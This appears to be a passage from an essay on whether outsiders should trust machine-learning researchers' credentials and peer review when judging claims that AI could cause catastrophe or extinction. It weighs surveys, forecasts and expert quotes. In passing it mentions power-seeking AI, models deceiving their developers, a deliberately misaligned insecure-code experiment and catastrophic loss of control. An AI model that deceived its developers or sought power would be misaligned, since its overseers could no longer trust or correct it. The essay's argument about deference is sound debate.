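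Technical claims and catastrophe claims differ most on the condition of shared standards. When a reviewer says that a proof skips a step or that a baseline is badly tuned, the authors know what a satisfactory answer would look like. There is no accepted way to settle a dispute with a reviewer who thinks a 10% chance of extinction should be 1%. The position tracks' criteria don't help, because two papers with opposite conclusions can both meet them.

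Double-blind review serves equality of authority fairly well within the field, at least when reviewers don't recognize the authors. It does nothing for people who never take part, and ICLR's limit on papers without a qualified reviewer mainly targets newcomers. The chairs say they don't want to exclude people for lack of academic qualifications, and that many such papers were excellent in 2026. For a new training method, conference experience is a reasonable sign of who is qualified, and Longino's "tempered" equality allows for that. For a claim about pandemics or nuclear war, the most qualified critic may be a virologist or a retired officer with no conference experience in machine learning.

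*Inclusion and Objectivity* (Levisohn, 2001) describes a hard case for this kind of equality. When Thabo Mbeki was president of South Africa, his public skepticism about the cause of AIDS drew new attention to a few scientists who denied the accepted role of HIV. A community that had to give every dissenter equal weight forever could never act on what it knew. So critics deserve a hearing and an answer, but those who ignore good answers can lose standing, whether they predict doom or dismiss it.

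Freedman (2009) raises a more basic objection in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, arguing that Longino's objectivity ultimately amounts to agreement among people about standards that depend on their context. If that is right, a community could meet all four conditions and still be wrong. The conditions are still useful to an outsider as a list of ways criticism can fail. When the claims are about catastrophe, conference review fails in two of these ways, because it has no shared standard for the probabilities and rarely includes critics from other relevant fields.

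### Reasons to defer

Technical competence matters for parts of the argument. In the case of Turner's theorem about power-seeking, for example, technical knowledge eventually weakened the case for alarm. An experienced machine learning researcher is more likely than a philosopher or a journalist to notice the problem that Turner came to see in the theorem's treatment of reward. People who train models can also better judge whether an experiment on deliberately spoiled models is relevant to ordinary ones. An outsider should usually trust their judgment over a layperson's on such questions.

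This kind of competence covers only some of the premises in the argument for catastrophe. Someone can know exactly how a model comes to deceive its developers without having any special insight into whether governments would notice in time.

Defenders of deference can also point to the scrutiny that follows publication. Other researchers repeat important experiments, build on them and publish objections, so a result that has survived several years in the literature has passed a much harder test than three reviews. The insecure-code experiment has some of this support, since Soligo and colleagues repeated and extended it. This is a good reason to trust a well-tested result, but less of a reason to trust a person's list of publications, because the list looks the same whether later researchers confirmed the papers, refuted them or never read them. Most papers also get far less attention than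 the famous ones.

Another argument for deference is that many arguments about AI catastrophe never faced a referee, so they lack even the weak filter that a conference provides. David Thorstad, the philosopher who criticized the power-seeking theorems, has also written papers criticizing effective altruism, a movement that takes catastrophic risks seriously. In a forum comment, he says the most common reason leading journals reject these papers is that referees or editors consider the positions he attacks too poor to deserve comment. If he is right, many of the unrefereed arguments would do badly in peer review.

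Thorstad is describing his own rejections, and they came from journals in philosophy and related fields, not machine learning conferences. His experience also suggests that if referees reject careful refutations because they think the target is silly, an outsider who searches the literature will find little of either the argument or the reply. A missing review shouldn't change the outsider's confidence in a claim, which is why the unexamined premise in the illustration above stayed at 70%.

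### Reasons to give standing less weight

Reviewers mostly test a paper's theorem or experiment and leave alone the wider premises on which people disagree, so acceptance gives an outsider less reason to defer on those premises. Reviewers are free to object to sweeping claims, and experienced ones probably would if a claim were absurd, but acceptance gives a reader little help with claims that are merely doubtful.

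Noise in peer review undermines any claim that a single acceptance proves merit, but much of the luck averages out over a career or across a survey of 1,500 people. Averaging does not remove mistakes that researchers share, and those who attend the same conferences and read the same papers may all overrate the same argument, or all dismiss it.

Averages also hide how much the respondents disagree. In the 2023 survey, the answers on extinction ran from 0% to 100%. The 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress accelerates dramatically. Of the respondents, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the odds were about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. All of them had published at NeurIPS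 or ICML, so an outsider can't use that credential to tell which side is right.

The most damaging objection is that building AI systems and forecasting their effects are different skills. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts' forecasts of AI's economic effects differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Technical knowledge helps most with predicting the pace of progress, so it would leave much of that disagreement unresolved. The study covered economic forecasts, not forecasts of catastrophe, but it would be strange if a catastrophe without precedent were easier to forecast.

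CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), for example, summarizes a report in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons because of strict safeguards in command and control systems. RAND added that this could change if governments build AI into the chain of decisions. A machine learning researcher may know how often a model makes a certain kind of mistake, but not which officers must confirm an order or what they would do if the computer seemed wrong.

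The best reply is that nobody else has a record of predicting unprecedented catastrophes either, so an outsider who distrusts the builders has no obviously better guide. Builders may also notice a dangerous new ability before others do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AI experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The public's median date was 2037, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record at forecasting in general, gave 2028. Expertise in AI made little difference to forecasts of how long a task models could do at that success rate by the end of 2026, for which all three groups gave medians between 3 and 3.5 hours.

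This reply justifies listening to the builders along with other people, but it doesn't make their estimate of the probability of extinction a finding. A shortage of good forecasters is a reason for more uncertainty, not for more trust in the forecasters available.

### The same questions for people who warn and people who dismiss

Public arguments about AI often rely on the speaker's standing. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, the news site Semafor ran the story *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). It quoted, among others, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano is a pioneer by the conferences' own measure, having co-authored an influential 2017 NeurIPS paper on training AI systems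 with human preferences. That experience makes Christiano worth listening to on whether current training methods produce systems that people can control. It is a much weaker guide to how soon such systems will be deployed with enough power to cause a disaster, or whether people could recover from one.

Hubinger works on alignment, so the 10% estimate is an informed opinion about how training can go wrong. But it also depends on what companies and governments will do over ten years, and on whether a misaligned system could kill everyone. No conference has reviewed the number, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

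Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, takes the opposite view. CityNews quotes him as saying that the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water" and that they help AI companies recruit certain people. A security researcher is well placed to judge whether an AI agent could break into a power grid. But in the quoted remarks he doesn't identify a false premise. He gives a motive for spreading the arguments, and an argument that helps a company recruit can still be sound. Both he and Hubinger may well have better reasons than fit in a news story.

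Motives matter on both sides, mainly because they affect which opinions an outsider hears. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the big AI laboratories, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss and Neel Nanda put it at no less than 10%. The organizers admit that they recruited people through their own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are very worried, but not a reliable basis for estimating how many.

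People who want reassurance can also quote figures selectively. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Portfolio notes that this doesn't contradict the 10% median, because someone can consider extinction a real possibility and still worry more about other problems. The 3% isn't proof that researchers consider the risk negligible, just as the 10% isn't proof that the risk is 10%.

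Two sides can be treated alike and still have different amounts to prove. Someone who says the arguments for catastrophe are weak only needs to find a bad premise, but someone who says catastrophe is very unlikely is making a forecast and needs evidence for it, just as Hubinger does. Thorstad respects this difference by calling certain arguments inconclusive and leaving readers to work out how weak those arguments are and what probability follows.

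Even a reliable probability would not settle what governments should do. Authors who answered the latest AI Impacts survey were almost evenly divided on which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34% chose faster than now, 29% the current pace, and 34% slower.
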